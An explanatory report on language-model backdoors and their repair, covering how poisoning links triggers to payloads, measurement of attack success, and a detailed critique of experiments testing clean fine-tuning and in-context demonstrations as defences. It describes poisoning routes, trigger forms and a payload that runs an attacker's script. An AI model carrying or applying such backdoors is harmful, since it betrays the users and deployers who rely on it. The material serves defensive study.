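# Repairing backdoored language models with continued training or in-context examples

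## What a backdoor is and what would count as repairing it

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present in the input. The model otherwise works as its developers intended, but the trigger makes it produce an output or take an action that an attacker chose in advance. Security researchers call this output or action the payload. Attackers usually install backdoors by data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in data that somebody else will use to train a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The resulting classifier mislabelled any picture carrying the patch.

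The thorough way to remove a backdoor is to find the poisoned training data, delete it and train a new model. This requires that someone can find the data, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An owner may therefore prefer to repair the existing model, either by training it further or by leaving it unchanged and putting correct worked examples in the prompt. Whether either method works depends a good deal on what counts as a repair.

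### How a model is made, and where poison gets in

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts these weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, much of it from the public web. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to respond in a particular way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce good answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training favours those that receive a high score. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

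Poison can enter at any of these stages. Anyone can publish a web page that a pretraining crawl may pick up, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this route is less well studied. In RL, an attacker can put the backdoor into the reward model, which then gives high scores to the wrong outputs whenever the trigger appears and so trains the backdoor into the language model (see the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026).

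### How the trigger becomes tied to the payload

Suppose a cinema chain uses a language model to label film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. An attacker wants bad films to look good. He slips some negative reviews into the fine-tuning data, inserts the word "marzipan" into each, and labels them all "positive". The trigger is "marzipan" and the payload is the label "positive". (The example is invented, but not far-fetched. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) recounts an experiment in which the word "screenplay" did the same job.)

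During training, an algorithm compares the model's label for each review with the label in the data and shifts the weights to reduce the error. Over the whole dataset it tries to make this sum small:

Σ loss(model(review), true label) + Σ loss(model(review + trigger), payload)

The first sum runs over the honest reviews and the second over the planted ones. In the planted reviews, nothing except "marzipan" predicts the label "positive", since the rest of the text is a complaint about the film, so training reduces the error most easily by strengthening the link from that word to that label. The honest reviews hardly ever contain the word, so the new link adds almost no error to the first sum. Training can therefore make both sums small at once.

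A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary behaviour intact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a model without poison, so nobody would find the backdoor from those scores.

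By the same arithmetic, further training may not repair the model. If the cinema chain trains its model further on honest reviews, the model already labels nearly all of them correctly, so there is little error to correct, and none of it concerns "marzipan". Changing the weights may still gradually remove the link as a side effect, but this has to be tested by experiment.

A trigger can take many forms besides a single odd word. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that consist of a misspelling, a sentence, a grammatical construction, a change of punctuation or a rewriting into mock-Shakespearean English. An attacker can also spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a case in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger, so trying to repair the model by fine-tuning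 could activate the backdoor. Payloads vary as much as triggers do. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the payload is a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

### Measuring the backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. To measure it, the cinema chain adds "marzipan" to negative reviews and counts how many the model labels "positive". Including positive reviews would count correct answers as successful attacks. Even an unpoisoned model usually mislabels some negative reviews, so an ASR of 3% may be no more than the ordinary error rate. This problem doesn't arise with a payload as unusual as a particular download command, which the unpoisoned models of Hu and colleagues never produced, with or without the trigger.

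Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Attackers want it high so that the backdoor stays hidden, and defenders want it high so that they can keep using the model after the repair. A repair that brings ASR to zero by making the classifier inaccurate on all inputs would not help the cinema chain.

The rate of false triggering is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers sent 5,000 ordinary requests to each backdoored model. With a one-word trigger, 0.8% to 1.2% of the requests set off the backdoor by accident; with a two-word combination, 0.2% to 0.3% did. In a harder test, Souly and colleagues gave their models a string that resembled the trigger but did not match it, and called the share of normal responses "near-trigger accuracy". For the film reviews, that would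 mean trying "marmalade". A backdoor that also fires on "marmalade" is easier to set off by accident. Its real trigger is broader than the attacker's word, so someone who trains against only that exact word could miss the rest.

None of these measures tells how much correct behaviour a repair brings back. For that one can compute a recovery share from the accuracies that researchers publish:

recovery share = (repaired − poisoned) / (benign − poisoned)

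All three terms are accuracies on triggered inputs. "Benign" is the accuracy of a comparison model trained only on clean data. *BadNL* (2020) used the same reference point to define a successful attack on a text model. The comparison model must also be tested on triggered inputs because some triggers make the task harder for any model. For example, a review in mock-Shakespearean English is difficult to label even for a model without a backdoor.

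Here are invented results for the three models on negative reviews that contain "marzipan":

| Model | "Negative" (correct) | "Positive" (payload) | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Poisoned | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Repaired | 70% | 3% | 27% |

The recovery share is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 60/80, or 75%. A share of 0% would mean that the repair did not improve accuracy, and 100% that the model does as well on these reviews as if it had never been poisoned. The share is negative if the repair lowers accuracy, and it becomes unreliable when the poison did little damage, because a small denominator magnifies noise. It is not a standard metric. The closest metric in the survey by Zhou and colleagues is the performance drop rate, 1 − poisoned/benign, which measures the damage (89% in the table) but not how much of it a repair undoes.

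### One try or many

Chatbots and agents usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can bring out the payload on one occasion and not on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 32, this comes to about 27%. A residual backdoor (the part that still works after a repair) can seem negligible on a single try but still be useful to an attacker who gets many.

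Hu and colleagues run the agent 32 times on each prompt and record a success if the payload appears at least once, a measure known as Pass@32. They argue that an agent in use encounters the trigger across many turns and users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems right for a payload that takes over a machine. It is less suited to the cinema chain, where one mislabelled review does little harm.

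The formula cannot convert a Pass@32 averaged over many prompts back into a per-try rate, because p differs between prompts. Suppose one prompt in fifty yields the payload half the time and the other forty-nine never do. The average per-try rate is 1%, as before, but Pass@32 is only about 2%, because extra tries make no difference on the other forty-nine. False triggering should also be measured over the same number of tries as ASR. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, but at that rate the chance of producing it at least once in 32 independent tries would be 1.9%.

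### Three things "repaired" can mean

Judged by ASR alone, the repair in the table above is perfect, because the repaired model answers "positive" exactly as often as the benign one. But it labels over a quarter of the complaints "neutral", so removing the payload has only partly restored the correct answer. This difference could not appear with only two labels, because every complaint not labeled "positive" would be correctly labeled "negative". A third label makes it possible for an answer to be neither the payload nor correct, and free text allows many more such answers.

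A more demanding aim is to remove the association between trigger and payload from the weights. A model can answer every triggered review in the test correctly and still contain the link from "marzipan" to "positive", suppressed by something else. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that the original backdoors remained dormant in neural networks after existing defences, and reactivated them with small changes to the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also makes the point that a very low ASR does not show that the backdoor's features are gone. One way to check is to poison the repaired model again with a few examples and see how fast the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026)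 reports this test on a model that handles images and text, where 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR after the older defences.

How much this matters depends on the owner's plans. Correct answers may be all the cinema chain needs if it will never train the model again and nobody varies the trigger. But a dormant link remains a risk if the chain means to keep fine-tuning on reviews from strangers. Removing the link doesn't guarantee correct answers either, because it can damage other behavior that depends on the same weights.

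### Repair without training

One conceivable kind of repair takes very little computation because it relies on a language model's ability to follow examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains four film reviews with their correct labels and then a fifth without one, the model will tend to continue the pattern and label the fifth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the solved examples demonstrations. If the fifth review contains "marzipan", the hope is that the four correct labels will outweigh the link that poisoning created. Zhou and colleagues list one such defence, by Mo and co-workers, among those that need no access to a model's internals. Defensive demonstrations can stop the payload and may restore the correct answer, but their effect ends with the prompt, and the association remains in the model's weights.

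### What the defender has to have

Repair methods differ in what a person needs to carry them out, so a method that looks best in theory may be impractical.

| Repair | Must be able to change | Must possess | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive demonstrations | The prompt | A few correct examples | Nothing about the backdoor |
| Clean fine-tuning | The weights | A larger set of correct examples | Nothing about the backdoor |
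| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Tasks and a trustworthy score | Nothing about the backdoor |
| Training on triggered inputs with correct answers | The weights | Correct answers to those inputs | The trigger |
| Training against a reconstructed trigger | The weights | Correct examples | In easier versions, the payload |
| Mixing in clean weights | The weights | An unpoisoned copy of the base model | Nothing about the backdoor |

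Access depends partly on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, while a closed one is available only through an interface. Some providers still let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo this way.

The assumption that the owner has clean data is stronger than it appears, because the model was poisoned by data that also seemed clean. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough data he can trust. It is easy to check four film reviews for a prompt by hand, but not fifty thousand for fine-tuning.

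Outside a laboratory, the assumption most likely to fail is that the defender knows the trigger. A defender who knows that the trigger is "marzipan" can target the backdoor directly by training on correctly labelled reviews that contain the word. For a defender who doesn't know the trigger, NIST reports from work by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, "masterpiece" also makes a "positive" label more likely, because it expresses praise, and statistics alone don't show that "marzipan" is the word an attacker planted.

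## One experiment that tried both repairs on the same models

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted a backdoor in four language models and then tried two repairs separately on each: putting correct worked examples in the prompt and training further on clean data. The models are now old, two from Meta's LLaMA2 family (2023) and two from Google's Flan-T5 family (2022), but the experiment compares the two repairs directly because it tested both on the same poisoned models and the same task.

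The paper by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2024) is mainly about an attack. The first version, posted in February 2024, contained no defences, and they added two in the October revision. In May 2025 they retitled the paper *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation*, and they still claim in the abstract that the two defences "effectively rectify the behavior of LLMs". The published results support that claim for some models and tasks and contradict it for others.

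### The poisoned models

The researchers poisoned the models during instruction tuning, a form of SFT in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. For the repair experiments, they added a learned trigger of one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) to 60 of the 4,000 training examples, or 1.5%. Most of the paper's attack results use only 40 poisoned examples, which gives a slightly weaker backdoor. With the trigger present, LLaMA2-13b labelled 2.9% of negative film reviews correctly after 40 poisoned examples and 0.9% after 60.

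The experiment used two tasks. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative", and the payload was "positive", as in the cinema example. In Massive, the model sorts short requests, of the kind people make to a voice assistant, into 18 domains, and the payload was "email". A question about the last film to win an Academy Award belongs in the domain for general questions, but a poisoned model filed it under "email" when the trigger was attached.

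Each test used 500 samples. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned LLaMA2 models scored within one percentage point of benign models on both tasks. Qiang and colleagues say all their poisoned models behaved completely normally on such inputs, but this slightly overstates the result for Flan-T5-3b. The poisoned version labelled 88.9% of negative reviews correctly, against 94.5% for the benign version.

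### The two repairs

For the first repair, Qiang and colleagues put two correctly labelled examples before each test question. They took the idea from Mo and co-workers, who retrieve task-relevant examples from a pool of clean data in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*. Qiang and colleagues instead drew their examples at random from the instruction-tuning data, and they report no test with more than two.

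The second repair, which they call "continuous learning", is clean fine-tuning. They trained the poisoned models further on "additional clean samples" from the same datasets. The paper doesn't give the number of samples, the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. Its supplement does describe the instruction tuning that installed the backdoor, which used 4,000 examples in batches of 32 and went through them twice, for 250 weight updates. The repair would have taken as much computation as that if it used the same settings, but it may have taken a tenth as much or ten times as much.

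The missing number matters to anyone who wants to copy the repair. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), other researchers found that attacks through instructions succeed less often as the number of clean fine-tuning examples grows. Some later work on repair does report this number. The method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) works with a small number of clean samples, for example 128.

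Qiang and colleagues name a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 26 GB in the usual 16-bit format. They may have compressed the larger models, or frozen the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. If they trained added weights, the poisoning and the repair could both have changed only that small set. That would have made the backdoor easier to remove by clean fine-tuning than it is for an owner whose backdoor could be anywhere in the network.

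The researchers also knew which samples were clean, because they had poisoned the data themselves. An owner without that knowledge might draw at random from the 4,000 examples used to poison the model, 1.5% of which were poisoned. Two demonstrations drawn this way would both be clean about 97% of the time (0.985²). A thousand fine-tuning examples would include 15 poisoned ones on average, and training on them would reinforce the backdoor along with the correct behaviour.

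### Film reviews

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Qiang and colleagues report, with negative and positive reviews in separate rows. The last column is for ONION, a word filter they ran for comparison.

| Model | Reviews | Benign | Poisoned | Demonstrations | Clean fine-tuning | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | Negative | 96.5 | 10.9 | 42.1 | 98.0 | 49.4 |
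| LLaMA2-13b | Negative | 96.1 | 0.9 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Flan-T5-3b | Negative | 94.5 | 6.1 | 7.09 | 97.6 | 50.0 |
| Flan-T5-11b | Negative | 96.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Positive | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 86.1 | 52.3 |
| LLaMA2-13b | Positive | 98.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Flan-T5-3b | Positive | 98.8 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Flan-T5-11b | Positive | 98.0 | 88.3 | 82.1 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

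The negative reviews matter most, because the payload happens to be the right answer for positive ones. With two demonstrations, LLaMA2-13b went from getting almost every negative review wrong to getting 92.1% right. LLaMA2-7b improved but still got more than half of them wrong. The Flan-T5 models barely improved. If about half of the 500 test reviews were negative, Flan-T5-3b got two or three more right, and Flan-T5-11b about ten more. Model size cannot fully explain these differences, because Flan-T5-11b is larger than LLaMA2-7b and gained far less. The two families also differ in architecture and earlier training.

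Clean fine-tuning brought accuracy on negative reviews back to between 95.7% and 98.0% on all four models. Three of them scored higher on these reviews than their benign counterparts, which had never been trained on poisoned data. But all four scored lower than their benign counterparts on positive reviews. The gap was largest for LLaMA2-7b, which scored 86.1% against 99.2% for the benign model. Some of the improvement on negative reviews may therefore come from the models answering "negative" more often, which raises accuracy on negative reviews and lowers it on positive ones.

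The recovery share has the same weakness when computed from negative reviews alone, so the next table also shows it for the average of the two accuracies.

| Model | Demonstrations, negative reviews | Demonstrations, average of both | Clean fine-tuning, negative reviews | Clean fine-tuning, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 36% | 37% | 102% | 86% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96% | 96% | 100% | 97% |
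| Flan-T5-3b | 1% | −3% | 104% | 98% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 4% | −2% | 102% | 95% |

On average, clean fine-tuning is a good repair for LLaMA2-7b rather than a perfect one, and the demonstrations produce a slight net loss for the Flan-T5 models. The two examples lowered Flan-T5-11b's score by about six points on positive reviews and raised it by about four on negative ones, so an owner of that model would have done better not to add them to the prompt.

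The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b may get so many positive reviews wrong because the extra training made it worse at film reviews in general, or because the trigger still has an effect but now pushes the answer towards "negative". Testing the repaired model on reviews without the trigger would separate the two explanations, because only general damage would lower accuracy there. Qiang and colleagues report accuracy on such reviews before the repairs but not after them, so clean accuracy after repair, one of the basic measures of a repair, is unknown for all four models.

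### Sorting requests into domains

Clean fine-tuning did less well on Massive. The paper has no results for demonstrations on this task, although it says they also improve domain classification.

| Model | Benign | Poisoned | Clean fine-tuning | ONION | Recovery, clean fine-tuning | Recovery, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 91.8 | 16.5 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 72% | 101% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 93.0 | 7.5 | 76.6 | 92.0 | 81% | 99% |
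| Flan-T5-3b | 91.0 | 16.5 | 68.4 | 85.0 | 70% | 92% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 91.6 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 87.4 | 74% | 94% |

Qiang and colleagues write that clean fine-tuning restored the models to "levels comparable to benign models". This is fair for the film reviews, except the positive ones on LLaMA2-7b, but hard to defend for Massive, where the repaired models were still 16 to 23 points short. Chance doesn't explain a gap of this size, because the margin of error is about four points either way with 500 test samples and an accuracy near 70%.

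The paper reports only accuracy and doesn't separate wrong answers of "email", the payload, from other mistakes. A residual backdoor probably caused most of the mistakes, because the poisoned models could sort requests without the trigger about as well as benign models could, and more correct examples of the same task are unlikely to have made them much worse at it. If the payload accounts for the whole shortfall in accuracy, roughly one triggered request in five still set off the backdoor after the repair.

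Other papers differ on how well these repairs work. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* cites the demonstrations as an effective defence against some attacks on instruction tuning, but in this experiment they worked well on only one of the four models, LLaMA2-13b. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2024), which studied poisoned instructions, concludes more cautiously that clean demonstrations might weaken such backdoors "to some degree". It also reports that its own backdoors resist continued fine-tuning, so the good results on film reviews may not carry over to other attacks.

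### The word filter

ONION, which Qi and co-workers published in 2020, filters the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. It uses a second language model to find words that don't fit their surroundings, then deletes them before the text reaches the main model. Deleting the trigger keeps the backdoor from activating, but if ONION misses the trigger or deletes a word essential to the meaning, the answer will probably be wrong.

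On Massive, this filter beat clean fine-tuning on every model, by 14 to 22 points, and brought both LLaMA2 models back to roughly the benign level. Qiang and colleagues nevertheless call ONION ineffective on most of the models, "especially for the sentiment analysis tasks". They argue that their trigger hardly disturbs the flow of a sentence, so the filter has little to detect. But they measured this on film reviews, and an extra word may stand out more at the end of a short request to a voice assistant.

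Their description does fit the film reviews for three of the four models. For Flan-T5, the filter seems to have caught the trigger about half the time. The model labeled most positive reviews correctly whether or not the trigger remained, but only about half of the negative ones.

The results for LLaMA2 are stranger. The researchers applied the trigger they had learned on LLaMA2-7b to LLaMA2-13b without changing it. The filter acts only on the text, so with the same settings both models should have received the same filtered reviews. Yet the larger model labelled 94.0% of positive and 93.0% of negative reviews correctly, while the smaller one did little better than chance on either. A surviving backdoor can't explain this, because it would have kept the smaller model's accuracy on positive reviews close to 100%. Perhaps the filter settings differed between the two runs, or the smaller model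 handled the filter's damaged sentences poorly. Until someone repeats the test, the LLaMA2-7b result is weak evidence against ONION.

Accuracy on triggered inputs doesn't show whether a defence has removed the backdoor. On Massive, ONION gave the highest accuracy on these inputs, but like demonstrations it left the backdoor intact in the weights. If the owner switches the filter off, or passes the model on to somebody who doesn't use one, the trigger will work as well as before.

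### Baselines and missing tests

The recovery shares above depend on the benign models' accuracy, which the researchers probably measured only on clean inputs. The formula requires accuracy on inputs with the trigger, but the benign accuracies in the repair results are identical to those the paper lists for inputs without it. This should matter little for film reviews. In the same paper, another attack appended a meaningless string to each review and failed to install a backdoor in Flan-T5-3b, which still labeled about 98% of the reviews correctly with the string in place. On Massive, the trigger is an ordinary word that may itself suggest email, so even a benign model might make a few more mistakes when it is present. The true recovery there could be somewhat higher than the table shows.

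The benign accuracies also changed between versions of the paper. On Massive, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues reported 76.0% for Flan-T5-3b and 74.5% for Flan-T5-11b in February, but 91.0% and 91.6% in October. With the February figures, clean fine-tuning would have recovered 87% and 98% of the lost accuracy instead of 70% and 74%, and "comparable to benign models" would have been a much better description of the Flan-T5 results. The October figures are the better baseline because the researchers published them together with the repairs. On SST-2, the benign accuracies changed as well, while those of the models with 40 poisoned examples stayed exactly the same. The researchers seem to have retrained the benign models but not the poisoned ones.

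Repeating the repair experiments would be useful in any case, because each result is a single number with no range. The two demonstrations were drawn at random, and a different pair might have given LLaMA2-7b a result well above or below 42.1%. Fine-tuning results can also vary with the order of the training examples.

The researchers tested the repairs against only one kind of trigger, although they had built four other attacks to compare with their own. Two of those attacks use a writing style or a grammatical construction as the trigger, which a word filter can't simply delete. The researchers also didn't test the repairs on the school mathematics problems they had attacked, where the model has to write out its reasoning and a correct answer is much harder to restore than a label. Because they didn't try re-poisoning the repaired models, it is unknown whether clean fine-tuning removed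 the backdoor or only suppressed it.

The researchers also never combined the two repairs, although this would have taken little extra work. LLaMA2-7b was the obvious model to try, because clean fine-tuning restored its accuracy on negative reviews but lowered it on positive ones, while demonstrations left its accuracy on positive reviews at 100%. Adding two labelled examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt might have corrected its bias towards "negative", or it might have made no useful difference, as with Flan-T5.

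## Clean examples in the prompt

In the experiment by Qiang and colleagues, two correct examples in the prompt repaired LLaMA2-13b almost completely but had almost no effect on the Flan-T5 models. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, first posted in November 2023, Mo and colleagues tested this repair on more kinds of trigger, with up to thirty examples at a time. They had in mind a company that builds a product on someone else's model and controls only the text it sends to that model.

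### Building the prompt

The company first collects a pool of clean examples. Mo and co-workers call an example clean if its label is correct, even if it contains a trigger, since any phrase could be a trigger and nobody can check for them all. When a query arrives, the company's software picks some examples from the pool, shuffles them, and places them between an instruction and the query. It leaves the query unchanged, including any trigger.

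For the cinema chain, the finished prompt might look like this:

> Label each film review positive, negative or neutral.
>
> Review: The heist is clever and the cast are clearly having fun.
> Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of people shouting in corridors.
> Label: negative
>
> Review: The film runs for 95 minutes and opens on Friday.
> Label: neutral
>
> Review: The plot makes no sense marzipan and the jokes are stale.
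> Label:

Mo and co-workers compared three ways of picking the examples. The simplest draws the same number at random from each class, so five per class means ten examples for a task with two labels and thirty for a task with six. The second picks the examples closest in meaning to the query, using a separate program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. For the third, which they call "self-reasoning", they asked ChatGPT, rather than the backdoored model, to explain why the label was right for 15 examples of each class, and then drew at random from these explained examples.

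### Results on LLaMA2-7b

The main experiment used LLaMA2-7b with 10% of its fine-tuning data poisoned, far more than the roughly 1% typical of such attacks. The triggers were rare strings of letters such as "cf", a fixed sentence, text rewritten in Biblical style, and an unusual grammatical construction. Besides SST-2, Mo and co-workers used Tweet Emotion, which has four labels, and Trec, which sorts questions into six types. The table gives the ASR in percent, with five examples per class. The last column shows back-translation, another defence, which translates the query into Chinese and back to try to remove the trigger.

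| Task | Trigger | No defence | Random | Similar | With reasons | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 99.12 | 17.28 | 29.71 | 10.31 | 29.03 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 99.01 | 60.00 | 64.14 | 52.85 | 50.00 |
| SST-2 | Biblical style | 69.08 | 38.49 | 42.00 | 27.63 | 31.35 |
| SST-2 | Grammar | 100 | 55.00 | 61.18 | 40.46 | 33.77 |
| Tweet Emotion | Rare word | 30.59 | 7.65 | 8.69 | 6.03 | 22.94 |
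| Tweet Emotion | Sentence | 40.21 | 7.18 | 8.69 | 6.26 | 11.70 |
| Tweet Emotion | Biblical style | 75.71 | 27.35 | 24.91 | 23.29 | 63.62 |
| Tweet Emotion | Grammar | 90.85 | 23.75 | 17.84 | 23.06 | 35.11 |
| Trec | Rare word | 99.19 | 39.51 | 52.55 | 12.02 | 48.27 |
| Trec | Sentence | 100 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 76.17 |
| Trec | Biblical style | 52.34 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.38 |
| Trec | Grammar | 100 | 5.70 | 6.92 | 0.20 | 7.74 |

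The examples lowered ASR in every case, but by very different amounts. Examples with reasons added cut it from 100% to 0.2% on Trec with the grammar trigger, but only from 99.01% to 52.85% on SST-2 with the sentence trigger, which is about what random guessing between the two labels would give.

Part of this gap may come from the tasks rather than the repair. A model that guessed at random would produce the payload half the time on SST-2 but only one time in six on Trec. Trec prompts also contained three times as many examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the number of examples rose with the number of labels.

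Examples with reasons did best, or tied for best, in eleven of the twelve cases. Picking similar examples did worse than picking at random in eight of the cases, which surprised Mo and co-workers. They tried four other programs for finding similar examples, and none did clearly better. Back-translation beat all three kinds of example on SST-2 for the sentence and grammar triggers, so even a company that can only change its prompts sometimes has a better defence than examples.

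Mo and co-workers don't report accuracy on triggered inputs, so the recovery share on Tweet Emotion and Trec is unknown. On SST-2, it can be estimated from the attack success rate because the dataset has only two labels. They don't report a benign model trained on the same data, so the estimate uses the poisoned model's clean accuracy of about 96.5% instead. When the examples include reasons, the estimated recovery share is about 93% for the rare word, 48% for the sentence, 63% for the Biblical style and 62% for the grammar trigger.

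The repair can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Accuracy hardly changed on SST-2, but it fell from about 97% to about 89% on Trec, and by five to eight points on Tweet Emotion when the examples included reasons. For the grammar trigger on Trec, the loss is 8.6 correct answers per hundred ordinary questions, so the repair would raise the total number of correct answers only if more than about one question in eleven carried the trigger. An owner might still accept the loss if the payload does serious damage.

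Mo and co-workers attribute this loss to a mismatch between the fine-tuning prompts, which contained one question each, and the test prompts, which put thirty worked examples before the question. When they added examples to the fine-tuning prompts, clean accuracy on Trec with thirty examples rose from 90.0% to 97.8%. But a company that rents a closed model cannot apply this fix, because it does not control how the developer trains the model. Mo and co-workers also report only clean accuracy for the model fine-tuned with examples, so nobody knows whether clean examples would still weaken a backdoor learned that way.

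The longer prompt also makes each query more expensive. If a Trec question with its label takes 20 tokens, thirty examples add 600 tokens, and written reasons add more. The company has to pay for these extra tokens on every query because the repair lasts for only one prompt.

### Other triggers and other tasks

A trigger can also sit in the instruction instead of the text to be labelled. Mo and co-workers tested six such triggers on Flan-T5-large, with 1% of the training data poisoned and one random example per class in the prompt. Some triggers were ordinary-looking instructions in an unusual style, and others were encoded strings of characters. On SST-2, which has two classes, five of the six triggers had an ASR between 79% and 97% without examples and between 8% and 26% with them. The sixth trigger's ASR fell from 21% to 15%.

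On Trec, the ASR fell below 1% for five of the six triggers. The exception, at 33.37%, may be a misprint, because the Trec and Tweet Emotion figures seem to have been swapped, judging by the clean accuracies beside it. Clean accuracy fell by no more than about five points in any of these tests. Back-translation did badly against the encoded strings, which translation leaves unchanged.

Free text was much harder to repair. In one attack, the trigger is a topic and the payload is a negative slant in what the model writes about it. A LLaMA2-7b model with this backdoor wrote negative answers to 48.63% of requests about Joe Biden, against 1.13% for a clean model. The best set of examples lowered this to 35.48%. For requests about OpenAI, the best set lowered the rate from 80.65% to 55.25%, against 5.85% for a clean model. These reductions, which Mo and co-workers call satisfactory, removed only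 28% of the negativity added by the backdoor for Biden and 34% for OpenAI.

Even that result relied on example requests about topics close to the trigger, Donald Trump and the AI company DeepMind, with answers from a clean LLaMA2-7b. A defender who doesn't know the trigger topic wouldn't know which related topics to pick, and one who has a clean copy of the same model could use that instead of repairing the backdoored one.

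Mo and co-workers tried one to five examples per class on the classification tasks, and more examples generally helped. Shuffling the examples gave a lower ASR than grouping them by label. Language models tend to favour a label that appears several times near the end of the prompt.

All of this assumes that the company knows its users' task, which it doesn't for a general assistant. Mo and co-workers therefore also tried a mixed pool, with three examples from each of 28 unrelated tasks. They used a small separate model to estimate which of these examples would most influence the answer. They ran this test on Llama3 8B, a 2024 model, with SST-2 reviews as the queries. For comparison, they tried two prompts without examples. In one, they told the model to describe the query in a sentence before labelling it. In the other, they asked the model afterwards whether its first answer was correct.

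| Trigger | No defence | Film review examples | Unrelated examples | Describe first | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.67 | 57.35 | 75.55 | 9.65 | 23.36 |
| Sentence | 100 | 69.41 | 58.22 | 64.91 | 30.70 |
| Biblical style | 98.68 | 32.02 | 10.86 | 35.53 | 38.38 |
| Grammar | 95.18 | 45.29 | 74.78 | 24.45 | 28.18 |
| Instruction | 100 | 3.18 | 56.08 | 4.71 | 1.21 |

The unrelated examples sometimes worked better than film reviews and sometimes much worse. With the rare-word backdoor, they also cut clean accuracy from 96.05% to 71.70%, which is hard to reconcile with Mo and co-workers' claim that this method has little effect on clean inputs. Asking for a description first did far better than real examples against the rare word (9.65% versus 57.35%). It also needs no labelled data, so a company could reasonably try it before building a pool of examples.

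### Why the examples might work

Mo and co-workers attribute the repair to in-context learning. In their account, the examples show the model what the task is, so it should rely on the content of the review and be less affected by the trigger. This is plausible, but they assume it without testing it. They could have given the examples wrong labels, or replaced them with filler text of the same length, and checked whether ASR still fell.

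Two of the paper's results fit the explanation poorly. Examples from unrelated tasks don't show a model how to label film reviews, yet they lowered the ASR for the Biblical style on Llama3 8B to 10.86%, further than film-review examples did. The written reasons also fit poorly, because the sample answer calls the sentence negative before explaining why. A model that copies this pattern chooses its label before it writes the reasons, so it can't be using them to reach the right answer.

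A simpler possibility is that the examples make the prompt unlike the ones in which the model learned the backdoor. It learned to produce the payload straight after a single review, but the examples add ten other reviews and a new answer format. Mo and co-workers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this kind of mismatch, which could weaken a backdoor in the same way.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, built backdoors meant to survive changes of prompt, in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. During poisoning they added a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values, which made the backdoors carry over to new prompts better than ordinary fine-tuning did. They then tested twelve wordings of the film review task that the models hadn't seen during poisoning. The backdoors in the smaller models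 worked better with some wordings than others, but the 6-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate above 90% with all twelve.

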